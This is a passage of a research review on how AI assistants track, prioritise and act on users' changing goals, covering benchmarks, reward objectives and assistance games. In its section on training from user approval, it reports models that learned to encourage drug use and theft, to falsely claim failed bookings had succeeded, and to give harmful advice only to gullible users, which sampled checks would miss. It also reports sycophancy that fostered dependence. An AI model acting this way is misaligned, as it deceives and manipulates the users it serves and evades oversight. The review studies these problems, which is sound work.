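| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |

All nine models lost between 16 and 22 percentage points in mathematics, where their scores had been almost perfect. Their losses elsewhere varied much more. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost three points on database queries and two on software, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing on software. With 50 software tasks, two points is one task, so the smallest losses may be due to chance.

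The length of the conversation doesn't explain the losses. GPT 5.1 solved 87 percent of the mathematics problems after a four-turn conversation with one change of each kind. Its score was 87.5 percent with three extra turns that only repeated earlier messages, but it fell to 82 percent when those turns introduced three more changes instead.

In mathematics, task switches lowered GPT 5.5's score the most. It solved 96 percent of the problems when the only complication was two late details, 97 percent with two corrections and 87.5 percent with two switches. But on research questions, late details alone cut its score from 65 to 46 percent, while switches cut it only to 62 percent. Perhaps when details came late, it began searching with too few clues and its early findings misled it.

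### Losing track, or failing for another reason

A model can give the wrong answer because it has lost track of the user's goal, or because it identifies the goal correctly but fails at the task. To measure the first kind of failure, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current goal after every turn of the mathematics conversations. It was right 98 percent of the time in conversations with two late details and 96 percent with two corrections, but only 82 percent with two switches.

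In one test of reminders, the simulated user restated the correct current goal and all its details at every turn. On database queries where the goal switched twice, this raised GPT 5.5's score from 65 to 75 percent, still below the 80 percent it scored when the task came in one message. So the model sometimes failed even when told the right goal, apparently because the earlier conversation interfered. Instructing the model to list the relevant details before answering also helped, though an assistant that has lost track of the goal may list the wrong ones.

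Extended reasoning made little difference. GPT 5.1 scored 83 percent in the mathematics conversations without it and 82 percent with it. Training looks more promising. After fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning on converted mathematics problems, the small open model Qwen3-4B improved from 64 to 76 percent in the conversations and did no worse on single messages. The researchers tested this only on mathematics, so the model may have learned something specific to such problems rather than a general skill.

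The zeros for software arose because several models, including GPT 5.1, ran out of tool calls and timed out. Each model could use its tools, such as searching or editing files, 100 times per turn. These models used most of their calls to look through files, and fewer than 4 in 100 calls ran or changed any code. A zero here therefore doesn't show that a model misunderstood its user. GPT 5.1 solved 50 percent of the software tasks when the only complication was late details, and 62 percent when it was corrections.

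The researchers doubled the allowance for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 because these models reached the limit more often. DeepSeek's steady score on software may therefore be partly due to its larger allowance.

Most of the simulated users also helped their assistants by announcing changes with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that", which real people often leave out.

### Changes that the user doesn't announce

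*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark in which the user's goal can change without the user saying so. A simulated customer might ask for black jeans, decide during the conversation that grey would be better, and mention this only if the assistant asks about colour. The opening request also has a flaw, which may be a missing detail, a false assumption or an ambiguity.

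The default customer starts with 10 units of patience and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each wrong proposal. The assistant's own searches don't reduce it. An assistant that asks one question and makes two wrong proposals uses up all 10 units and must then submit its best guess if it hasn't already.

When the customer's patience falls to a set level, their goal can change, with a probability of 60 percent. It can also change when a question prompts them to reconsider. Asking more questions can make a change happen sooner but can't raise the maximum number of changes, which is one by default.

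The researchers ran the test in a simulated online shop and in customer service for a retailer and an airline. The table gives average scores out of 100 for three assistants built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The third keeps a list of the customer's requirements, crosses out those that later evidence contradicts, checks proposals against the list, and uses what it learns about good questions from one customer with the next.

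| Assistant | Online shop | Retailer | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goals can change* | | | |
| Never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Asks freely | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Asks and keeps a list | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |
| *Goals stay fixed* | | | |
| Never asks | 61.6 | 73.4 | 56.9 |
| Asks freely | 62.5 | 86.9 | 62.5 |
| Asks and keeps a list | 62.7 | 86.4 | 63.1 |

Asking helped most at the retailer, where mistakes change real orders. The list made almost no difference when goals stayed fixed, but added about four points when they could change. This is consistent with the list helping mainly by removing outdated requirements. However, the differences are small, and results at the airline varied by several points between runs.

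Asking questions still helped when a better model was used. With GPT-5.5 in place of DeepSeek, the score at the retailer was 49 without questions, 69 with questions, and 80 with both questions and the list.

To see whether assistants were still pursuing the old goal, Zhang and colleagues checked whether final answers that failed after a change would have satisfied the customer before it. At the retailer, this was true of 66 percent of failures for the assistant that never asked and 72 percent for the one that asked freely. The second figure is higher only because asking prevented many of the other failures. Among all retail tasks in which the right answer changed, the assistant that never asked gave an outdated answer in roughly 44 percent, compared with roughly 32 percent for the one that asked freely. In the online shop, fewer than a tenth of failures fitted the old goal, so most had some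 other cause.

An assistant can't infer a change in goals from a conversation in which nobody has hinted at it. These failures are therefore better evidence of whether the models check before acting than of how well they understand what customers say. Deciding when a check is useful enough to risk annoying the customer is a separate problem.

### Simulated customers and real ones

The results depend heavily on the type of customer. Zhang and colleagues built five types from a psychological theory of decision-making styles. On the same retail tasks, the assistant that asked freely scored 77 with "dependent" customers, who volunteer information and have more patience, but 41 with "avoidant" ones, who refuse to answer half of the questions. The researchers intended these types as stress tests and don't claim that they represent the population, so an average across them wouldn't predict how an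 assistant would do with the public.

Simulated customers also have more clearly defined goals than real ones. A program specifies exactly what they want at every moment, and they switch from one complete goal to another. A real customer who is wavering between black and grey jeans has no such goal, and the assistant may help create one by asking.

The researchers compared their benchmark with 16,596 conversations collected over ten weeks from an unnamed working AI agent service. Among the conversations on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7 percent showed some mismatch between what the user wanted and what they had communicated. The conversations with a mismatch involved more tool calls and received lower ratings on average.

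That figure includes unclear requests as well as changed goals, so it doesn't measure how often people change their minds. It also leaves out the conversations the judges disagreed on, which may well be the most confusing ones. Some of the lower ratings could be due to difficult tasks, which are harder both to describe and to complete.

### Remembering for six months

Some tests of memory and personalisation cover much longer periods. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 people who each chat with an assistant for six months, producing about as much text as a 400-page book. Life events occasionally change what a person wants. In one example, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She tells the assistant about the job but not about her new preference. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected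 or liked, and the model must choose the reply that suits her best from five options. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 53 percent of the time. Ten models did worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing, partly because the researchers kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. When models were wrong, they picked the outdated reply 29 percent of the time on average, compared with the 25 percent expected if their errors had been spread evenly.

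All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but by an average of only 2.7 points. They were also bad at identifying preferences that had stayed the same for six months, so most of the difficulty does not come from change.

A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of change. It tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences.

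| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5 | 63.5 |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0 | 58.0 |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0 | 69.0 |

The models had failed to work out what the event meant for the person. Stating the new preference in a single sentence helped a lot. Removing all the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so finding the right ones wasn't the main obstacle.

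Ordinary memory systems don't solve this problem. Many search the history for passages that resemble the current question, but news of a promotion doesn't resemble a question about being liked. One standard search method found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 percent of questions, while picking passages at random would have found it for 22.1 percent. The two newer models scored lower when they wrote notes about the user and then answered from the notes, even though they were instructed to record any preference that had changed.

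A promotion may not change how someone likes to talk, so Li and colleagues checked whether people would infer the intended change. They showed people the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then asked which of five preferences the user probably had now. The majority of three judges picked the intended answer for 87 percent of 60 questions. Their task was easier than the models', because they knew which preference was in question and didn't have to look for the event.

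Li and colleagues describe other recent tests of related skills. STALE checks whether a model notices when a later remark means an earlier fact is no longer true, and whether it rejects the old fact when a question assumes it. Memora covers periods of up to three months and penalises answers that rely on obsolete memories.

### How often do people change?

Li and colleagues also tried to measure the rate of change in real people. Over 13 weeks, 160 participants filled in seven surveys. Each time, they described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated from 1 to 7 six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the same preferences again.

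The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. This was true of 17.5 percent of the 470 events they analysed. With a threshold of one point, the figure rises to 70 percent, and with four points it falls to 7 percent. Because the rate depends on the threshold, an assistant has to decide how large a change would matter for the choice at hand. For example, it can update a playlist after a smaller shift than it would need to update a pension plan.

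By the three-point standard, about five in six events did not change people's preferences. An assistant that learned from HorizonBench to expect new tastes after every promotion would make the same mistake as the learner that treated one complaint about lettuce as a new goal.

The share of lasting changes may be even lower than 17.5 percent. People's ratings vary even when nothing has happened, and the estimate doesn't subtract this variation. A change seen after two weeks may also fade by the tenth week. The sample was also narrow, since nearly all the participants were under 40 and 87 percent worked in data annotation or AI training.

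### What studies over months still lack

The time between messages matters as well as their number. Suppose an assistant assumes a 5 percent chance per week that Alice's goal has changed in either direction. If its belief is 0.95 and she then sends nothing for 12 weeks, the belief should fall to about 0.63 before it reads her next message. A model that counts only turns would produce the same belief after 12 weeks as after one minute.

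*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example. Someone who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the topic, while someone who mentions them once a week for ten weeks may be at greater risk, though the amount of text could be similar. The paper cites research showing that language models reason poorly about elapsed time, even when given exact dates.

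Good evidence about long periods is scarce. Controlled trials can show what causes a change, but they typically last only weeks, participants drop out, and people may behave differently when they know someone is reading their conversations. Companies have records of natural use over much longer periods but keep most of them private, and it isn't easy to separate an assistant's effects from everything else in a person's life using these records. Most simulations of users cover only a few conversations and become less realistic as they go on.

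HorizonBench leaves this gap because it surveyed real people over time without giving them an assistant, and tested assistants only with simulated people. A more informative study would follow people for a year as they use an assistant, regularly ask them outside the conversations what they want, and compare their answers with what the assistant inferred. It would also need a comparison group without an assistant, because the assistant might cause some of the changes in people's goals.

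## Deciding which of a person's goals to serve

Suppose Alice's assistant makes no mistakes about what she wants. It knows that on the first day she sincerely wanted it to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and that tonight she sincerely wants it to forget that instruction and order a burger. It still has to decide whether to place the order, because obeying either request means disobeying the other.

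Carroll and colleagues, who devised the story, compare this to weighing the preferences of different people, except that the assistant can influence what Alice will want later. In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it supports her unhealthy eating. She ends up truly content, though on the first day she might have found this outcome horrifying.

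### When the assistant can change the person

Researchers usually model decisions over time as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues add a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything that affects the person's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the assistant's actions can change the person as well as the world:

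P(next state, next θ | state, θ, action)

In a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, any version of the person can score any step, even one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. People do make such judgments. For example, someone can object today to a plan to deceive them next year, even if they would enjoy the deception.

The model doesn't determine whose scores should count. If no plan is best according to every version of the person that could come about, the researchers call the problem normatively ambiguous.

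In their main example, an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his natural state when the assistant stops. The two versions of Bob score each step like this:

| Version of Bob | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

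Suppose the assistant does the same thing for four steps. The totals depend on which Bob does the scoring.

| Who scores the four steps | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | 40 | 200 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 40 | 400 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 40 | −400 |

In the first row, the natural Bob gives the first conspiracy theory −100, and the Bob created by that theory gives each of the next three 100. Over only two steps, doing nothing would score 20 and the conspiracy theories 0, but over three or more steps the conspiracy theories score higher. If only the final Bob's opinion counts, they score higher after a single step, because he gives that step 100.

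Most people would probably side with the natural Bob. But Carroll and colleagues tell another story with the same numbers. Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy. When she is tired she hates the nudges, but when she is energetic she wants them, even for times when she will be tired. Here many people would side with the energetic Diana, even though the trainer created her.

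A rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so it can't satisfy someone who has both intuitions. A fuller description of the two cases might distinguish them, but somebody would have to decide which facts to include.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an assistant could pursue when a person's reward function can change.

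| Objective | Whose scores count | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours turning people into versions that are easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to manipulation |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences, and can still cause harmful changes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still cause harmful changes |
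| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing its goals can still change the person for the worse |
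| ParetoUD | Every possible version, compared with inaction | One objecting version can block everything except inaction |

Existing methods resemble some of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward, because contractors judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

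Lock-in happens when an assistant keeps someone's preferences as they were when its developers measured them. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at that point, the initial-reward objective favours showing him conspiracy theories forever. If he stopped believing them, the assistant would try to convert him again. Measuring his preferences again wouldn't necessarily help, because if he still believed them, he would ask for more.

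The initial-reward objective, which scores everything by a person's initial preferences, can still give an assistant a reason to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he will dislike the life and rate every step of it −10. The objective still favours making him a poet and keeping him one.

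Limiting how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence either. Clickbait pleases users at first but makes them trust the recommendations less, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it every time, while one that plans further ahead can account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason. But planning further ahead also makes converting Bob worthwhile.

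Under ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, the assistant can choose a plan only if every possible version of the person considers it at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. Among those plans, the assistant picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies.

This rule favours whichever version of a person prefers inaction. If inaction means that no food arrives, the first-day Alice can veto the burger, but tonight's Alice can't veto getting nothing. The rule might still allow a chicken wrap if both versions of Alice would rather have it than nothing.

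Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what an assistant should optimise when a person's preferences change. Designers have to choose between caution, which may leave the assistant doing very little, and difficult judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

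Their examples show that each objective can fail, which takes only one case, but not how often such failures would happen in real products. The researchers chose the numbers by hand, as plausible answers that each version of a person might give. They also assumed that the assistant knows all the person's possible reward functions and what would cause each one. Real assistants don't know this, but the assumption strengthens the argument because the choice is difficult even with that knowledge.

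Adding up the scores assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which philosophers and economists dispute. This weakens the argument that converting him is right if he really enjoys conspiracy theories that much. If the natural Bob knew that the assistant would add up the scores, he could also change his −100 to −1,000, and the other Bob could raise his own score in response.

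### What training on approval does

Developers don't have to intend this influence. An assistant trained on users' approval may learn to change or mislead users because that is an easy way to get approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

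Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model started with safety training. As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal. As a booking assistant, it learned to say the booking had succeeded when it hit an error that users couldn't see. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

In the therapy setting, the researchers also tested what happened when only some users rewarded bad advice. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. Even when they made up just 2 percent of users, the model learned to recognise them and give them harmful advice, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this.

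Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that their simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in general. The model was also much weaker than current assistants.

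In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they may have caused the problem. The company said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

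*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports sycophancy in 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own, people who talked to a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments are more direct evidence of influence than the OpenAI case because they measured a change in what people intended to do, but they don't show that the change lasted.

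Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to many potentially harmful conversations with Claude. They also examined a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, and kept the 360 that most often led another model to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest didn't much change the share that took over the user's judgement. The preference model therefore didn't correct the behaviour, though raw user ratings might have made it worse. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

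The same researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions rose over the year, especially from about June. They couldn't identify the cause. Claude had changed, but the people who chose to leave ratings and what they were willing to discuss may have changed too.

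### Tonight's request or the earlier promise

Alice's story raises two independent questions: whether the assistant should order the burger tonight, and whether it may soothe her worries until she no longer wants to eat well.

One argument for ordering the burger is that tonight's Alice is the person who will eat it or go without. She is an adult, and the assistant works for her. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit discussed a related view, the present-aim theory, on which people should act on the aims they have now, without giving special weight to those they will have later. Applied to Alice, however, this view supports the refusal on the first day and ordering the burger tonight. Parfit thought people can't judge their lives from outside time, because they always judge at some particular moment.

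Deferring to tonight's request would defeat the purpose of Alice's earlier instruction, which she gave for evenings when she would ask for something else. Deference can also encourage manipulation if developers reward an assistant for every request it satisfies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a philosophy paper by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and others, warns that such a system might persuade users to make requests that are easier to satisfy. For example, Alice's assistant might steer her towards burgers because they arrive faster than salads.

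A defender of deference can answer the second objection by saying that an assistant can follow its current instruction without trying to increase the number of instructions it will satisfy next month. That would rule out soothing Alice's worries to make her easier to please. The first objection is harder to answer without giving up the idea that only the present request counts.

Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* gives a famous example that supports honouring the earlier instruction. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to, because he regards his ideals as essential to who he is. Decades later he changes his mind and asks her to let him revoke the document.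 Many readers feel she has a duty to the young man that his older self can't cancel.

Alice's assistant is in the wife's position, and an AI system could keep such a promise more reliably than most spouses. But readers may find the example persuasive mainly because they admire the young man's ideals. If he had made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and had grown generous with age, few people would want her to hold him to it. A rule that always favoured earlier commitments would also hold people to selfish ones.

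The usual reply is to limit what a commitment covers. Alice was worried about cravings, so her instruction should apply when there is good evidence that she is having one. She probably didn't mean it to apply after a doctor had told her to gain weight, or after she had calmly decided that the diet wasn't worth it. Refusing her is also a mild measure, because she can still phone the restaurant herself. An assistant that controlled her bank account would need much clearer permission before refusing her anything.

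Under this view, soothing her worries would clearly be wrong because it would undermine the goal that Alice, on the first day, asked the assistant to protect.

### What Alice would want on reflection

An assistant could try to serve the goals Alice would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through calmly, instead of choosing between the two Alices. This is attractive because people already defer to their own better-informed judgement in small matters. For example, if Alice orders a burger because she has misread her test results and thinks she is cured, she would want the assistant to point out the mistake before dinner.

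Nobody can consult this ideal Alice, so the assistant has to imagine her, and it may imagine someone who shares its own views about food. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers have described the ideal observer as fully informed, impartial and calm, and that no real person ever reaches that state. Defenders can reply that the standard still helps correct particular errors. For example, an assistant can know that an ideal Alice would read her test results correctly without knowing everything else about her.

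The method works less well when a change in someone's values doesn't involve a mistake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes changes that come from learning something new from those that come from drift, a deliberate choice or a new way of life. After the second kind of change, the later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones, so more information won't show which to follow.

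The philosopher L. A. Paul takes this further in *Transformative Experience* (2014). People deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like, and becoming one may change what they care about. Paul argues that they therefore can't choose rationally in the ordinary way, by comparing how much they would value each outcome. Eating a burger won't change Alice like this, so the argument applies much less to an assistant's advice about dinner than to its advice about children or careers.

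Richard Pettigrew replied in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person can still choose rationally by taking a weighted average of what their different selves want. Suppose the first-day Alice gives refusal a score of 4 and the burger −6, while tonight's Alice gives refusal −5 and the burger 3. If the first-day Alice has weight w and tonight's Alice has the rest, the totals are:

refusal = 4w − 5(1 − w) = 9w − 5

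burger = −6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 9w

The assistant should refuse if the weight w is above 0.44 and order the burger if it is below. This makes the disagreement precise, but nothing in Alice's behaviour reveals the right weight. Carroll and colleagues consider the proposal a significant step forward but raise two problems. First, if the assistant chose a new weight at each decision, it might use 0.5 at noon and 0.4 at nine in the evening, so it would plan to refuse and then order the burger. Second, the first-day Alice's scores may already include her concern for what her later self would enjoy, in which case the average counts that concern twice.

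People can also reflect after the event. Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge is legitimate if people later judge that it left them better off. Pettigrew objected that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating that judgement. Soothing Alice's worries would pass, for example, because she ends up content. Pettigrew therefore suggested requiring that people approve of a nudge both before and after it. Soothing fails this test because the first-day Alice would not have agreed to it. ParetoUD extends the same idea from single nudges to everything an assistant does, so it also risks allowing the assistant to do very little.

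### Limits on how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran think the debate about which preferences to satisfy overlooks how people come to have them. Assistants inevitably influence what people want, through the options they list first as well as the advice they give. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose that an assistant should improve a person's well-being as best it can, subject to five constraints on how it changes them:

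- Inner coherence limits how much conflict it causes between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person would object to the whole course of events at the end.
- Bounded influence limits how far their preferences move from where they would otherwise have been.
- Epistemic integrity forbids making their factual beliefs less accurate, where those beliefs shape what they want.
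- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping their options open when the assistant is unsure of their goals.

Reflective endorsement alone would let the assistant soothe Alice's worries, because Alice judges the result at the end, when she is content. The other constraints have to prevent this. Playing down the risks of her diet would violate epistemic integrity. If the assistant told her nothing false but made burgers seem more and more delightful, bounded influence would be the main safeguard.

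That constraint compares the person's expected preferences with and without the assistant's influence, then adds up the differences over time:

sum of the differences at every step ≤ B

Each difference must also stay below a separate limit. Suppose Alice's interest in healthy food would be 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 without the assistant, and its encouragement permanently raises it to 0.7. This adds a difference of 0.1 to the total every week. If the cumulative budget B is 2, the assistant exceeds it in the twenty-first week, though it changed her only once. A cumulative limit can therefore penalise a lasting improvement more than a brief but much larger disturbance.

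A different baseline could fix this. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might compare itself with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. If Alice's assistant compared itself with a good dietitian, its encouragement might not count as unusual influence. But someone would then have to decide what a good dietitian would do, which again raises the question of which goals to serve.

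Kanwal and Tran accept that their constraints depend on such judgements, and leave open the baseline, the limits and how to measure preferences. They also admit that non-intervention is an inadequate baseline when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, but their own framework avoids this only by letting designers make more of these choices.

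The framework is more useful for judging months of suggestions than for judging a single order. It doesn't directly determine whether Alice gets her burger tonight, but it would count against an assistant that kept worsening the conflict between her cravings and her plans. Kanwal and Tran also think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. An app that only takes food orders would need less scrutiny than a companion Alice talks to for hours every day.

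### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences. People's preferences come from their values and reasons, and can be incomplete, conflicting or the product of bad circumstances. The paper proposes that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, much as people expect a doctor to meet the standards of medicine.

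Developers already do something like this, although they describe it differently. When contractors compare two answers for RLHF, they usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which they would personally enjoy. Their judgements teach the model the standards of a role. The model still has to learn what Alice wants, which is separate from learning how to help her.

According to the paper, a good assistant remains uncertain about a person's preferences and about the best answer to a hard choice. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might try to dissuade an angry person from hurting a neighbour.

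These standards rule out soothing Alice's worries to make her easier to please, but they give less guidance about whether to order the burger. Respecting her autonomy is a reason to order it, but respecting her values may be a reason to refuse. A critic could say that the proposal only restates the original conflict in different terms.

People settle many such conflicts by looking at the role someone has agreed to play. A waiter who refused to bring Alice a burger would be overstepping, but a personal trainer she had hired to be strict could reasonably refuse to buy her one. Her instruction on the first day made the assistant more like the trainer. It could therefore decline tonight's order without deciding which Alice is the real one, as long as she can change the arrangement. If she ended the arrangement after a calm discussion, the assistant would be more like a waiter again and should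 bring the burger.

Which goals an assistant serves depends on who defines its role. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is, but companies currently write most of the rules for their own products. Carroll and colleagues point out that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being. For example, a company that earns a commission on every delivery has a reason to build an assistant that takes orders rather than one that helps users stick to their long-term goals.

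## Acting, asking or waiting while the goal is uncertain

An assistant rarely knows exactly what a person wants, even when its role is clear. At seven in the evening, it might think there is a 70 percent chance that Alice wants salad and a 30 percent chance that she wants soup. It can order one, ask her, or wait until she says more. The best choice depends on the probabilities, how bad a mistake would be, and how much Alice minds being interrupted.

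### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this situation as an assistance game. A person and an assistant act in the same world, and at each step both receive the same reward:

reward = R(state, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

Here θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ from the start, while the assistant begins with a prior and updates it as it watches the person. Because the assistant's reward depends on θ, it has a reason to learn θ without a separate reward for asking or listening. It also learns to serve the person's desires rather than copy them, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it learns to make coffee for them without wanting any itself.

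A simpler approach is to learn a reward function by watching the person and then maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this can work badly if the person acts as though nobody were watching. In their example, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples.

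| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If the person were working alone, two staples would be the better choice, but the robot would take them as a sign of a strong preference for staples. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 in value and gains 4.10 from the robot's better-informed work. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

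If the assistant learns first and acts later, it also can't stop while acting to ask about anything it hasn't learned. In an assistance game, it can wait to ask Alice about dessert until she wants some.

Uncertainty also gives the assistant a reason to accept correction. Suppose the right order is worth 10, the wrong one −10 and a cancelled one 0. If the assistant is 70 percent confident and Alice can't cancel, ordering is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If she can cancel, and she cancels every wrong order and no right ones, it is worth 7 on average. Letting her cancel is still better if she misjudges less than 30 percent of orders.

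This reason weakens as the assistant grows more confident. When it is 99 percent confident, it should let her overrule it only if she is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. An assistant that is wrongly convinced that all her late-night requests come from temptation could therefore treat her corrections as more temptation.

### When the person knows that the assistant is learning

People who know that someone is learning from them often choose actions that are easy to interpret. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, build this into the assistance game. Their simulated person still follows the Boltzmann formula, but the utility of an action now depends on what the robot believes:

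P(action) ∝ exp(β × best total reward the pair can expect after it, given the robot's belief)

An action that corrects a mistaken belief therefore scores higher than it would if the person were alone. The robot accounts for this when it interprets the person's actions.

In one example, a person wants to make soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot thinks she is making salad. On her second turn, she does nothing. The robot doesn't work out that she wants soup if it assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe. If it instead expects her to be informative, it reasons that she would have added spinach for salad, and it helps her make soup.

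The researchers also calculated how often the pair would cook the right dish when there were four possible recipes.

| How reliably the person chooses | Person ignores what the robot learns | Person teaches and robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

These people were simulated, and they behaved exactly as the robot's model assumed. They also knew what the robot believed, but Alice can usually only guess what her assistant believes. If she pauses because her phone rings, an assistant that treats every pause as a clue to her goal may draw the wrong conclusion.

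The same action can also mean different things under different conventions. Fisac and colleagues point out that pressing a red button could mean "bring the red object" or, if both people expect it, "bring the blue one". People usually settle on the obvious reading, but both are mathematically possible.

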